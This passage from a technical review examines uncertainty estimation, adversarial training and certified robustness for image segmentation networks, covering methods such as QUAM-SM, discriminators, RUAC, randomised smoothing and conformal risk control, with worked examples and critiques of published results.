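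In a follow-up, *Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation Under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression*, Lennartz and Schultz (2026) also predict how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a hospital rejects segmentations with a Dice score below 0.80, and the predictor estimates 0.85 for two scans, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for one and 0.10 for the other. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the real score is below 0.80 is about 5% for the first scan and 31% for the second. This approach filtered out poor segmentations more reliably than score agreement did, and it kept many more good ones than predictive entropy did. It can be combined with the adversarial training.

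*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) has a similar aim for the Segment Anything Model, but trains extra networks to produce the altered images.

### Searching among models

A search near the image can overlook uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data. Suppose a network computes a pixel's logit as 5a + 5b − 4, where a and b are the values of two neighbouring pixels, and a equals b in every training scan. Networks that compute 10a − 4 or 10b − 4 would fit the training data equally well. The table shows each network's tumour probability for two new scans.

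| New scan | Weights 5 and 5 | Weights 10 and 0 | Weights 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

Searching over changes to the image on the first network gives the same result for both scans, because both have a logit of 1 and the same sensitivity to them. Searching over weights shows that the second scan's label depends on which of three equally good networks the developer trained.

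Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, call their version of this search QUAM. For a test image x and a trained network with weights w, it looks for a change δ in the weights that maximises

D(p(y | x, w), p(y | x, w + δ)), subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w + δ | D) ≤ γ.

The first D measures how far the two predictions differ, the D after the bar is the training data, and γ limits how much less plausible the new weights may be. An "adversarial model" is a network whose prediction on the test image conflicts with the first network's, but which fits the training data almost as well. Schweighofer and colleagues compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the judge unsure by offering an equally plausible account of events. They argue that ensembles miss many such alternatives because gradient descent tends to learn the features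 most strongly correlated with the labels, so separately trained networks often rely on the same features.

On ImageNet photographs, QUAM separated wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.867 for the original model's entropy and 0.780 for the disagreement within an ensemble. However, QUAM has to run one search per class for every test image. To keep this manageable on ImageNet, the team changed only the network's last layer.

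### QUAM-SM, step by step

One search per class is no longer possible when the output is a label map, because two classes and 512 by 512 pixels allow 2 to the power of 262,144 maps. Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted the method by choosing a few target maps. Their version, QUAM-SM, works as follows:

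1. **Segment the image** with the trained network to get a reference mask.
2. **Choose a target mask.** The preferred target is the reference mask after erosion, which shaves pixels off its edge, or dilation, which adds them.
3. **Copy the network and change the copy's weights** to bring its prediction closer to the target.
4. **Penalise a poor fit.** The penalty is the copy's mean loss on training images, minus the original network's loss and a tolerance γ. It is positive only if the copy fits the training data worse than the tolerance allows.
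5. **Keep a copy** only if its penalty is zero or less and it has moved closer to the target.
6. **Weight the copies** by exp(−penalty/T), scaled to sum to one, where the temperature T controls how strongly a better fit counts.
7. **Average the predictions** with these weights, take the entropy at each pixel, and split it into expected entropy and mutual information.

Suppose a search at a tumour's edge yields two copies with penalties of −0.01 and −0.02, and T is 0.01. Their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If they give a pixel tumour probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.71. The entropy is then 0.60 nats, of which 0.37 is aleatoric and 0.23 is epistemic.

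The published pseudocode puts a minus sign before the distance to the target, which would push the prediction away from the target. The text describes moving the prediction toward the target, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the public code.

The weights in step 6 don't correct for the bias in how the search finds models, although Jebril and colleagues present the weighting as importance sampling, which does. Importance sampling divides each model's plausibility by the probability of selecting it, and the formula in step 6 contains only the plausibility. Suppose 95 of 100 equally plausible networks leave a border where it is and five move it outwards. A search for outward shifts returns one of the five, and its weight doesn't account for how few networks move the border.

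### Agreement with annotators

The team tested QUAM-SM on two public datasets. REFUGE has 400 test photographs of the retina, on which seven experts outlined the optic disc and the cup inside it. The QUBIQ prostate set has seven test cases, each a single MRI slice with outlines from six experts. For each image, the team computed an entropy map from the experts' outlines and correlated it with the model's uncertainty map. The table shows the mean correlations.

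| Method | REFUGE, aleatoric | REFUGE, epistemic | Prostate, aleatoric | Prostate, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| QUAM-SM | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The gain on REFUGE is large. On the prostate set, the correlation for QUAM-SM's aleatoric map was only 0.02 higher than for test-time augmentation. The map's correlations had a standard deviation of 0.14 over seven cases, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

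The results don't support the claim that QUAM-SM separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement between experts measures only aleatoric uncertainty, so the epistemic map's correlation of 0.73 with it suggests that the map largely shows the same borders. Jebril and colleagues also note that the aleatoric map matches the experts better than the total does, but on REFUGE the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.79. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on three datasets with several raters per image. It also found signs that the two kinds of uncertainty were mixed, and an ensemble of ordinary networks did remarkably well on all the tasks.

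On REFUGE, the aleatoric correlation rose from 0.67 with two search iterations to 0.77 with ten and 0.80 with 40, then was 0.79 with 200. The 200 iterations are shared between two adversarial models, and each iteration uses a batch of four training images. Running 200 iterations for each of the 400 test images takes 80,000 weight updates, as many as 800 passes through the training set. Stopping at 40 takes a fifth as many updates without lowering the correlation.

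### Is part of the gain built in?

Erosion and dilation move the border of the mask, and the experts also disagree mainly at the borders of the disc and cup. QUAM-SM may therefore score well because its developers chose to direct its search to the borders. The comparison of target masks on REFUGE partly supports this explanation.

| Target mask | Aleatoric correlation | Epistemic correlation |
|---|---|---|
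| All background or all foreground | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Masks from training images | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Eroded or dilated prediction | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Without the border targets, QUAM-SM's aleatoric map did worse than an ensemble, dropout or test-time augmentation, which all reached 0.62. But this comparison seems to have used short searches, because the last row is close to the result for four iterations. Longer searches might have helped the other two targets too.

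The results for different kernel sizes complicate the explanation. The kernel is the small shape that sets how many pixels each erosion removes or each dilation adds. Sizes 3 and 5 worked best and size 9 lowered the aleatoric correlation to 0.65, but size 1 still reached 0.71. If size 1 means a single pixel, the operations leave the mask unchanged and the target is the network's own prediction. Much of the correlation may then come from the original network's entropy or the extra training during the search, rather than from moving borders.

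Two simple baselines would help settle the matter: the entropy of the original network, without any search, and a ring drawn around the predicted outline. Suppose that, in a 512 by 512 image, the experts disagree equally everywhere in a ring 8 pixels wide around a disc with a radius of 100 pixels. A uniform ring 12 pixels wide covering the first would have a correlation of 0.81 with their disagreement, although it contains no information about the model's uncertainty.

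A dataset in which experts disagree about more than borders would be a harder test. In the LIDC dataset of lung nodules, as Christensen and colleagues note, radiologists mostly disagree about whether a nodule is there at all. Up to three of the four outlines for an image can be empty. QUAM-SM's preferred targets are poorly suited to this. If the network predicts no nodule, eroding or dilating the empty mask leaves it empty, so these targets never include a nodule that the network missed. If the network does predict a nodule, three erosions with a 3 by 3 kernel delete it only if it is at most six pixels wide. Masks from training images could add a missing nodule, but probably in the wrong place.

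### A cheaper relative

*SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search. It keeps a trained 3D network fixed and adds a small module that uses features from the network's decoder. The module computes eight learned values per voxel, combines them with eight fixed patterns of plus and minus signs, and uses each combination to shift the network's logits slightly. A voxel counts as unstable if its class probabilities vary a lot between the eight shifts. The 3D network runs only once per scan.

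SegWithU produces two maps. The calibration map U lowers overconfidence by dividing the logits by √(1 + U). With U = 3, a logit of 3 becomes 1.5 and the tumour probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82, but the label stays the same. The ranking map orders voxels by how likely their labels are to be wrong. On heart MRI, its area under the risk-coverage curve was 2.49 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.53 × 10⁻⁴ for an ensemble (lower is better). SegWithU also ranked errors best on brain and liver scans, although the liver test set had only ten cases.

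The module needs labelled data because it learns from the network's known errors. The shifts seem to help, since replacing them with a module that predicts uncertainty directly worsened the heart result from 2.49 to 4.06. But none of the test scans came from scanners or hospitals excluded from training, so the results don't show how well the module would work on new ones.

### Would these maps survive an attack?

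The search finds fragile pixels but doesn't make them more robust. Before the search begins, an attacker can alter the image to change the labels or, as in the attacks by Ledda and colleagues, the uncertainty.

In the toy network, an image search would still work after the attack that moved the tumour pixel's logit from 0.8 to −0.61. With the same budget of 8/255, the search can move the logit back to 0.8 and so flags the pixel. The original image is always within range of a search whose budget is at least the attacker's, but in a deep network a gradient-based search may fail to find it.

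The search is less useful if the attacker wants to hide an existing error. Suppose the network already labels a tumour pixel as healthy, with a logit of −0.2. On the original image, a search of 8/255 raises the logit to 1.21, which flips the label and flags the pixel. If the attacker first lowers the logit to −1.61, the same search only brings it back to −0.2, so the label doesn't flip and the pixel isn't flagged.

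QUAM-SM searches over weights, and its adversarial models all start from the original network, so they probably share many of its weaknesses and may all mislabel the attacked image in the same way. Schweighofer and colleagues' experiment on "adversarial examples" doesn't test this, because it used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. QUAM's AUROC there was 0.872, about the same as an ensemble's 0.874.

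The confidence predictor by Lennartz and Schultz was trained on perturbed images, but those perturbations lower the predicted score, whereas an attacker would want to ruin the segmentation while keeping the score high. SegWithU, like SUPER-Net, makes no random draws, so an attacker could compute its derivatives without averaging. A developer could test both SegWithU and the confidence predictor with a two-stage attack like PGD+.

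## What do learned adversary networks add?

A gradient-based attack or search has to start again for every image. Some developers instead train a second network as the adversary, which can learn from the whole training set. The oldest kind is the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the segmentation network's label maps from an expert's. Newer adversary networks alter the training images. Most of this work is meant to handle scarce annotations, ambiguous images or unfamiliar data.

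### The discriminator game

Hung, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, built a discriminator that gives a separate answer for every pixel. Its input is either the segmentation network's class probabilities or an expert's reference map, in which every pixel has a probability of 1 for the annotated class and 0 for the others. Its output D is the estimated probability, at each pixel, that the map came from an expert. Each round of training works as follows:

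1. The segmentation network labels a batch of annotated images.
2. The discriminator's weights change to raise D on the reference maps and lower it on the predicted ones.
3. The segmentation network's weights change to raise D on its own maps while still matching the annotations.

The segmentation network minimises a combined loss,

L = L_ce + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_semi · L_semi.

L_ce is the cross-entropy between the predicted map and the annotations. L_adv is −Σ ln D, summed over all pixels, and is small when the discriminator classifies the predicted map as an expert's. L_semi applies only to images without annotations.

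Cross-entropy scores each pixel separately, so it penalises ten scattered errors as heavily as ten errors that form a hole in a car door. Each output of the discriminator depends on a patch of the label map about 94 pixels wide, so the adversarial term can also penalise ragged borders and stray specks. On Pascal VOC, with all the training images annotated, adding the adversarial term raised mIoU from 73.6 to 74.9. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes a variant called S4GAN, whose simpler discriminator gives one output for the whole map. When Hung's team replaced its discriminator with a single-output version, mIoU fell by about one point.

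### A confidence map for unlabelled images

The discriminator's output can also select pixels in unannotated images. The segmentation network labels the image, and wherever D exceeds a threshold, training treats the predicted label as an annotation. L_semi is the cross-entropy at those pixels. Hung and colleagues measured how accurate the selected labels were on Cityscapes.

| Threshold for D | Pixels selected | Wrong labels among them |
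|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.35% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.16% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 0.06% |

The map selects reliable labels, but at a threshold of 0.2, about 89% of the pixels it rejects are also labeled correctly. The interiors of roads and buildings are easy to label, so ranking pixels by the network's own highest class probability and selecting the same number might work nearly as well. The paper doesn't make that comparison.

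With one-eighth of the VOC images annotated, the mIoU was 66.0 for the ordinary network, 67.6 with the discriminator and 69.5 with the selected pixels added. Using every predicted label gave 67.2, so selecting pixels helped. Hung and colleagues warn that, without annotations, the adversarial term may over-correct a prediction to resemble a reference map. They therefore gave the term a tenth of its usual weight on unannotated images.

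Medical researchers have adopted both uses of the discriminator. *Learning with Limited Annotations* (2022) lists methods that use it to sharpen boundaries or to choose trustworthy pixels, but cautions that this kind of training may not converge easily. One team added a second discriminator because the first learned too little from a small annotated set. In *Adversarial Confidence Learning for Medical Image Segmentation and Synthesis*, Nie and Shen (2020) use the confidence map to find difficult regions and focus training on them.

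However, Hung's discriminator never receives the image, so it would give a correct tumour outline the same score if the outline were placed on another patient's scan.

### Coherent masks with calibrated frequencies

A discriminator can also damage the uncertainty map. If half the experts include a region and half leave it out, cross-entropy is lowest at a probability of 0.5. But reference maps contain only zeros and ones, so the discriminator can use a value of 0.5 to identify a map as predicted. The adversarial term therefore favours probabilities near 0 or 1.

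Kassapis, Dikov and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Adversarial Refinement for Stochastic Semantic Segmentation*, resolve this conflict by dividing the work between two networks:

1. The first network learns with cross-entropy alone and outputs class probabilities for each pixel. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. The second network, the generator, receives the image, these probabilities and random noise. Each draw of the noise produces one complete mask with sharp borders.
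3. A discriminator compares the masks with the experts' outlines.
4. A calibration term compares the average of many masks with the first network's probabilities.

The generator minimises

L_adv + λ · KL(average of the masks ‖ first network's probabilities),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two agree. Suppose one of four radiologists outlined a nodule and the first network gives its pixels a probability of 0.25. If the generator always returns an empty mask, the average is 0 and the penalty is ln(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats per pixel. If one mask in four contains the nodule, the penalty is zero. The calibration term only controls how often each pixel belongs to a nodule. The discriminator's feedback teaches the generator which pixels belong together, so the nodule appears whole in one mask instead of in fragments across all four.

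The team tested the method on the LIDC lung nodules, using 1,992 test images with outlines from four radiologists. Their main score, the generalised energy distance (GED), compares the spread of the sampled masks with the spread of the annotations:

GED = 2E[d(s, y)] − E[d(s, s′)] − E[d(y, y′)].

Here s and s′ are sampled masks, y and y′ are annotations, E is the average over all pairs and d is 1 − IoU. Suppose two radiologists draw the same outline and the other two leave the image empty. A model that always returns that outline scores 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, while one that returns it half the time and an empty mask otherwise scores zero. The second score, matched IoU, is the highest average overlap that can be reached by pairing masks with annotations. The table gives results for 16 samples per image.

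| Method | GED (lower is better) | Matched IoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net | 0.270 | 0.530 |
| Generator with cross-entropy in place of the calibration term | 0.639 | 0.477 |
| Calibrated adversarial refinement | 0.264 | 0.592 |

The improvement in GED over the hierarchical model is smaller than that model's standard deviation of 0.010, but the improvement in matched IoU is clear. When cross-entropy replaced the calibration term, the samples for each image showed no visible differences.

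The first network's probabilities limit how good the sampled masks can be. On street scenes with artificially swapped classes, the method's GED fell from 0.164 to 0.038 when Kassapis and colleagues trained the generator on the true probabilities instead of the first network's. They acknowledge that the first network's errors can carry over to the masks. An attack that lowers a nodule's probability from 0.25 to nearly zero would therefore probably produce empty masks, and because they agree, the segmentation would appear certain.

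### Training for low entropy

Networks usually become less certain on images unlike their training data, so the entropy of their predictions rises. *ADVENT* (Vu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) aims to remove this rise. The method trains a segmentation network on labelled frames from a driving simulator and unlabelled frames from real cameras. At each pixel, it computes −p(c) ln p(c) for every class c; these terms sum to the entropy. A discriminator learns to tell whether a map of these terms comes from a simulator frame or a real one, and the segmentation network learns to make the two kinds of map indistinguishable. The simulator maps mostly have low entropy inside objects and higher entropy along their borders, so the network also becomes more certain inside objects in real frames.

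This improved accuracy on real street scenes, but the entropy term does not depend on the correct labels. The risk is easiest to see in a simpler version that minimises entropy directly. With two classes and a logit z, the derivative of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p).

Lowering the entropy pushes each logit further from zero. Suppose the network gives 100 pixels a confidence of 0.7 and labels 70 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. If training raises the confidence to 0.95 without changing any labels, entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.20 nats. The network still labels 30 pixels incorrectly, and its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

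The discriminator in *ADVENT* can preserve the typical pattern of uncertain borders, but it can't detect whether the borders are in the right place. An alarm that uses entropy to spot unfamiliar images becomes less useful, because the training removes the difference in entropy that the alarm depends on. A hospital that adapts a model to a new scanner in this way should check the model's calibration on labelled scans from that scanner.

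### Adversaries that change style and shape

*ADVENT* can hide uncertainty on unfamiliar images, whereas *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (RUAC) is designed to keep uncertainty informative on such images. The Segment Anything Model gives one confidence score for a whole mask. RUAC keeps SAM 2's image encoder fixed and replaces its mask decoder with a Bayesian one that reports uncertainty at every pixel. Two other networks alter the training images. One changes the average colour and contrast of each object. The other bends the image slightly, especially at borders and thin structures, and bends the reference mask in the same way so that it still matches the image.

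These adversaries learn through a gradient reversal layer, which passes its input forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. If increasing a colour shift raises the loss, ordinary training would reduce the shift, but the reversed gradient increases it. A single backward pass can therefore train the decoder to lower the loss and the two adversaries to raise it, without the repeated attack steps of PGD.

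The adversaries also try to break the link between uncertainty and accuracy. Up to a constant factor, they maximise

e · exp(−u) + (1 − e) · exp(u),

where e is the error at a pixel and u its uncertainty, both between 0 and 1. For a wrong pixel, this is 1 when the uncertainty is zero and 0.37 when it is at its maximum. For a correct pixel, it rises from 1 to 2.72. According to the main text, only the adversaries learn from this term, but according to the appendix it also adjusts the decoder's uncertainty. The ablation removes the term and the altered images together, so it can't show which of them produced the gain.

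The team trained on one set of video frames and tested on 23 other datasets, with three clicks per object as the prompt. In the table, J&F is the average of an overlap score and a boundary score. PAvPU is the percentage of patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve. All rows use the same Bayesian decoder.

| Training images | J&F | PAvPU | AURC | Calibration error |
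|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.87 | 55.40 | 0.102 | 0.123 |
| Random noise | 80.81 | 52.24 | 0.112 | 0.126 |
| PGD | 79.90 | 52.89 | 0.115 | 0.130 |
| Patch attacks | 80.60 | 56.29 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Learned style and deformation | 81.62 | 63.72 | 0.092 | 0.117 |

Training on PGD examples, which contain small pixel changes, made all three uncertainty scores slightly worse on new kinds of image. The learned adversaries improved all three scores. On the dataset used for training, however, RUAC lowered PAvPU from 86.9 to 81.6.

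The jump in PAvPU overstates the progress, because the score also rises when a model becomes less uncertain everywhere. If 90% of patches are accurate and uncertainty is assigned at random, a model that marks 90% of patches as certain scores 82, while one that marks 10% scores 18. The paper's claim that a random estimator scores about 50 holds only if half the patches are certain or half are accurate. AURC doesn't require a threshold, but it also improves when the segmentation does. E-AURC, which subtracts the area for a perfect ranking, would show more clearly how much the ranking improved.

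Deleting mask fragments with high uncertainty raised RUAC's J&F score by 0.09 points, but it lowered the score of the model trained on unaltered images by 0.28 points.

### Synthetic colonoscopy images

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Diffusion-based Adversarial Attack for Realistic Colonoscopy Image Synthesis*, also create difficult training images, but start from invented polyps. They use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step:

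1. One diffusion model generates a new polyp mask.
2. A second generates a colonoscopy image to match it.
3. Ten steps of PGD make the polyp harder to segment.
4. A few denoising steps remove the visible traces of the attack.
5. The segmentation network trains on the real and synthetic images together.

The attack gives each polyp pixel a weight that depends on its logit. The weight is largest at a logit of zero and falls to 61% of its maximum at a logit of 2 and 14% at 4. The attack therefore concentrates on uncertain pixels, which mostly lie along the polyp's edge. Background pixels get no weight, so the attack encourages missed polyp tissue rather than false alarms.

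The method beat all eleven alternatives on two polyp datasets, leading the next best by at most 1.12 points of mIoU. The table shows what each part of the method contributed on the larger dataset, Kvasir-SEG.

| Synthetic training images | U-Net, mIoU | U-Net++, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Real masks, new images | 92.22 | 92.10 |
| New masks, new images | 92.66 | 92.39 |
| The same, with an unweighted attack | 92.68 | 92.81 |
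| The same, with an uncertainty-weighted attack | 93.10 | 93.06 |

The weighted attack added 0.44 points for U-Net and 0.67 for U-Net++. These gains are small for a test set of about 100 images, and the results don't show how much the scores vary between training runs. When a reviewer questioned the benefit, Jeong and colleagues described the gain from the attack alone as "relatively minor" and credited the uncertainty weights with the further improvement. They had applied the competing augmentation methods only to real images, so those comparisons also reflect the benefit of having new images. They scored only the label maps, so it is unknown whether the trained network's uncertainty improved.

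### Would these methods stop an attacker?

None of the main experiments in this section measured performance on attacked test images. The RUAC study used PGD and patch attacks only to make training images for comparison. The colonoscopy team attacked only synthetic training images.

A developer could keep a discriminator after training and use it to flag strange label maps. This might catch untargeted iterative FGSM, which the uncertainty detectors in the fourth section often missed but which left implausible label maps. A targeted attack that deletes a small lesion would be harder to catch, because the remaining label map could belong to a healthy patient. An attacker with access to the discriminator could also add −ln D to the attack's loss and search for a false map that the discriminator accepts.

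RUAC needs a different test because its training covers changes of colour and shape, while an attacker can change individual pixels. PGD+ would be suitable. As with SUPER-Net, it would not need to average gradients, because RUAC can compute its uncertainty without random sampling.

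## What can be guaranteed for a segmented pixel?

Attack tests give only an upper bound on a model's robustness. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes a pixel's label. Exact proofs are practical only for small networks, so most certificates for segmentation are statistical and hold with high probability.

### Certifying a pixel by vote

Randomised smoothing replaces a network's label with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the certificate for image classifiers in 2019, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to segmentation. Their algorithm, SegCertify, works as follows:

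1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image ten times, segment each copy, and note the most frequent label at each pixel.
2. Segment 100 new noisy copies and count how many give the pixel that label.
3. Test whether the label's share of the votes would exceed a threshold τ if the number of copies were unlimited.
4. Make the test stricter to allow for the number of pixels.
5. Certify the label if it passes, and abstain if it doesn't.

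Step 4 is necessary because a test with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly certify many pixels in a large image. With τ = 0.75, a single pixel needs 89 of the 100 votes to pass at that error rate. For a 512 by 512 image, the simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 97 votes. Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which relaxes the requirement slightly as more pixels pass. The chance of any wrong certificate in the image then stays below 0.1%.

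The certificate holds for any perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a shift that is small compared with σ leaves the old and new clouds mostly overlapping. In the worst case, a shift of size r lowers a vote share p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.25, a label with 75% of the votes falls to 50% at r = 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.169.

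The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so a hospital would have to use the vote. The certificate also holds when the hospital receives only the attacked image. If the attacker changed the image by less than R, the original image lies within R of the attacked one, so a certified label is also the majority label on the original image.

An attacker can still turn certified pixels into abstentions. A change of size 0.169 could lower the leading label's vote share from 80% to 57%, which keeps it in the lead but below the threshold. Fischer and colleagues' theorem states that the thresholded model's output stays the same, but their proof shows only that the leading label stays the same.

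### How small is the certified radius?

An L2 radius of 0.169 allows an attacker to change every pixel of a 256 by 256 greyscale image by about 0.17 of a grey level. The attacker could instead change about 1,850 of the 65,536 pixels by one full grey level, or a single pixel by 43 levels. The usual budget in earlier sections, a change of 8/255 to every pixel, has an L2 size of about 8, or 48 times the radius.

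The gap widens as images grow, because the L2 norm of a uniform change increases with the square root of the number of pixels. In a CT volume of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels with a 400 HU window, the same radius allows a uniform change of about 0.05 HU per voxel.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides detail that the network uses. Raising τ to 0.95 increases the radius to 0.41 without adding noise, but the label must then win a larger share of the votes. Fischer's team tested for this with 500 copies instead of 100.

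### Certified accuracy on street scenes and photographs

SegCertify needs a network trained on noisy images, which lowered accuracy on clean Cityscapes images from 97% to 91%. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) avoids this training by passing each noisy copy of the image through a diffusion model, which removes the noise, and then through an ordinary segmentation network. The certificate remains valid because the proof treats the two models as one. Removing the noise in one step worked better than removing it gradually, which could make objects such as a flower pot disappear.

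The table shows the percentage of pixels with a correct certified label, followed by the percentage of abstentions. The two can add up to slightly more than 100, perhaps because of rounding or because abstentions include pixels outside the scored classes.

| Method | Radius | Cityscapes | Pascal Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full resolution | 0.17 | 88, 11 | 55, 22 |
| SegCertify, full resolution | 0.34 | 34, 40 | 17, 41 |
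| SegCertify, quarter resolution | 0.17 | 84, 7 | 33, 13 |
| SegCertify, quarter resolution | 0.34 | 82, 13 | 23, 27 |
| Diffusion and transformer | 0.17 | 77, 24 | 67, 28 |
| Diffusion and transformer | 0.34 | 65, 36 | 54, 40 |

Laousy and colleagues report an average gain of 21 points over earlier work, but they compare their method with SegCertify at full resolution. On Cityscapes, shrinking the image before segmentation gave better results than diffusion at both radii, probably because shrinking averages out much of the noise. The gain on Pascal Context is more convincing, although part of it comes from a stronger segmentation network.

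Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, reduce abstentions by using coarser labels. If a pixel's votes are split between "car" and "truck", their method can certify it as "vehicle". The method uses the first set of noisy copies to choose how coarse to make each pixel's label, then tests that label on new copies. This lowered abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% on Cityscapes and from 21.7% to 14.2% on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes.

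Anani and colleagues give a coarser label a lower score because it carries less information. With 19 classes, a correct label that covers six of them scores 1 − ln 6/ln 19, or 0.39, compared with 1 for an exact label. Coarser labels could suit brain tumours, where "tumour" could replace an uncertain choice between swelling and dead tissue. They can't help when the only classes are tumour and healthy tissue.

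### Certificates for medical images

The same group applied diffusion and smoothing to medical images in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023). They used a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs, not medical images. The table shows certified Dice scores for one network, ResUNet++. The abstention column refers to the chest X-rays.

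| Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstentions | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% | 0.85 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% | 0.83 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% | 0.77 |

Without noise, the network scored 0.97 on the lungs and 0.93 on the clavicles. Large organs therefore lose little of their score, while the thin clavicles lose most of theirs at the largest radius. Even that radius allows a change of only a third of a grey level per pixel when spread evenly over a 512 by 512 X-ray.

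These scores also overstate performance because they ignore abstained pixels. Suppose the network certifies 600 pixels of a 1,000-pixel lesion correctly, abstains on the other 400 and makes no other mistakes. Ignoring the abstentions gives a Dice score of 1, while counting them as missed gives 0.75. If the network abstains on 5% of the pixels in a 512 by 512 image, those pixels could cover 13 such lesions.

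### One pass instead of a hundred

Smoothing took about 93 seconds per full-resolution Cityscapes image in Fischer's tests, compared with half a second for the network alone. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, need only one pass because they limit how sensitive the network can be. Their network is designed so that an image change of L2 size ε can change its logits, taken together, by at most Lε, where L is a known constant. A correctly labelled pixel is then safe up to

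R = (highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L).

The attacker's budget ε is shared across all the pixels, so an attack can flip several of them only if their squared radii add up to no more than ε². If every pixel has a radius of 0.02, a budget of 0.1 can flip at most 25. Massena and colleagues sort the pixels from most to least fragile and count how many fit within the budget. This count limits how many pixels an attack can flip but doesn't identify which ones.

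On Cityscapes, this method certified 81.8% of pixels as correct at a radius of 0.1, compared with 83.1% for smoothing when abstentions count as errors. Certification took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for smoothing. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing led by more, 84.8% to 77.3%.

The results on polyps in the Kvasir-SEG dataset are much weaker. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that an attack can't make the network miss more than 61% of the polyp pixels. With a budget of 0.3, the limit is 87%. The real worst case may be better, since the calculation allows combinations of logit changes that no image could produce. In tests on pet photographs, attacks did less damage than the certificates allowed.

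### A safety margin from a calibration set

Conformal methods limit the average segmentation error on new images by learning a safety margin from a calibration set, a group of annotated images kept out of training. To avoid missing tumour tissue, a developer can enlarge the mask by lowering the probability at which a pixel counts as tumour. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest enlargement for which

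(n · mean loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration images, the loss is the share of tumour pixels that the mask misses, and α is the error the developer will accept. Suppose 99 calibration scans have a mean loss of 0.18 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.3 and 0.09 at 0.2. For α = 0.10, the mean loss must be at most 0.0909, so the developer chooses 0.2. As *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) notes, the calibration set needs at least 1/α − 1 images for a loss between 0 and 1, which is nine for α = 0.10 and 99 for α = 0.01.

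The method works with any trained network, but the guarantee covers only the average over images. For example, a model that finds every tumour pixel in nine patients and none in the tenth has a mean loss of 0.10. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) groups images by properties such as object volume and controls the average of the groups' errors, which gives rare groups more weight.

The margin can also shrink the mask. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) raises the threshold or erodes polyp masks so that the share of false positives in the mask stays below a chosen limit with high probability.

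### Why an attack breaks the guarantee

Conformal guarantees require the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities. An attacker breaks this condition by altering the new image after calibration in a way chosen to cause errors. In the toy network, the 8/255 attack left the pixel with a tumour probability of 0.35, still above the 0.2 threshold. At 16/255, the probability is 0.12 and the pixel drops out of the mask. A weak attack may not push a pixel below the threshold, but the 10% limit on the average error is no longer guaranteed. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Gendler and colleagues demonstrated this failure for standard conformal prediction under L2 attacks.

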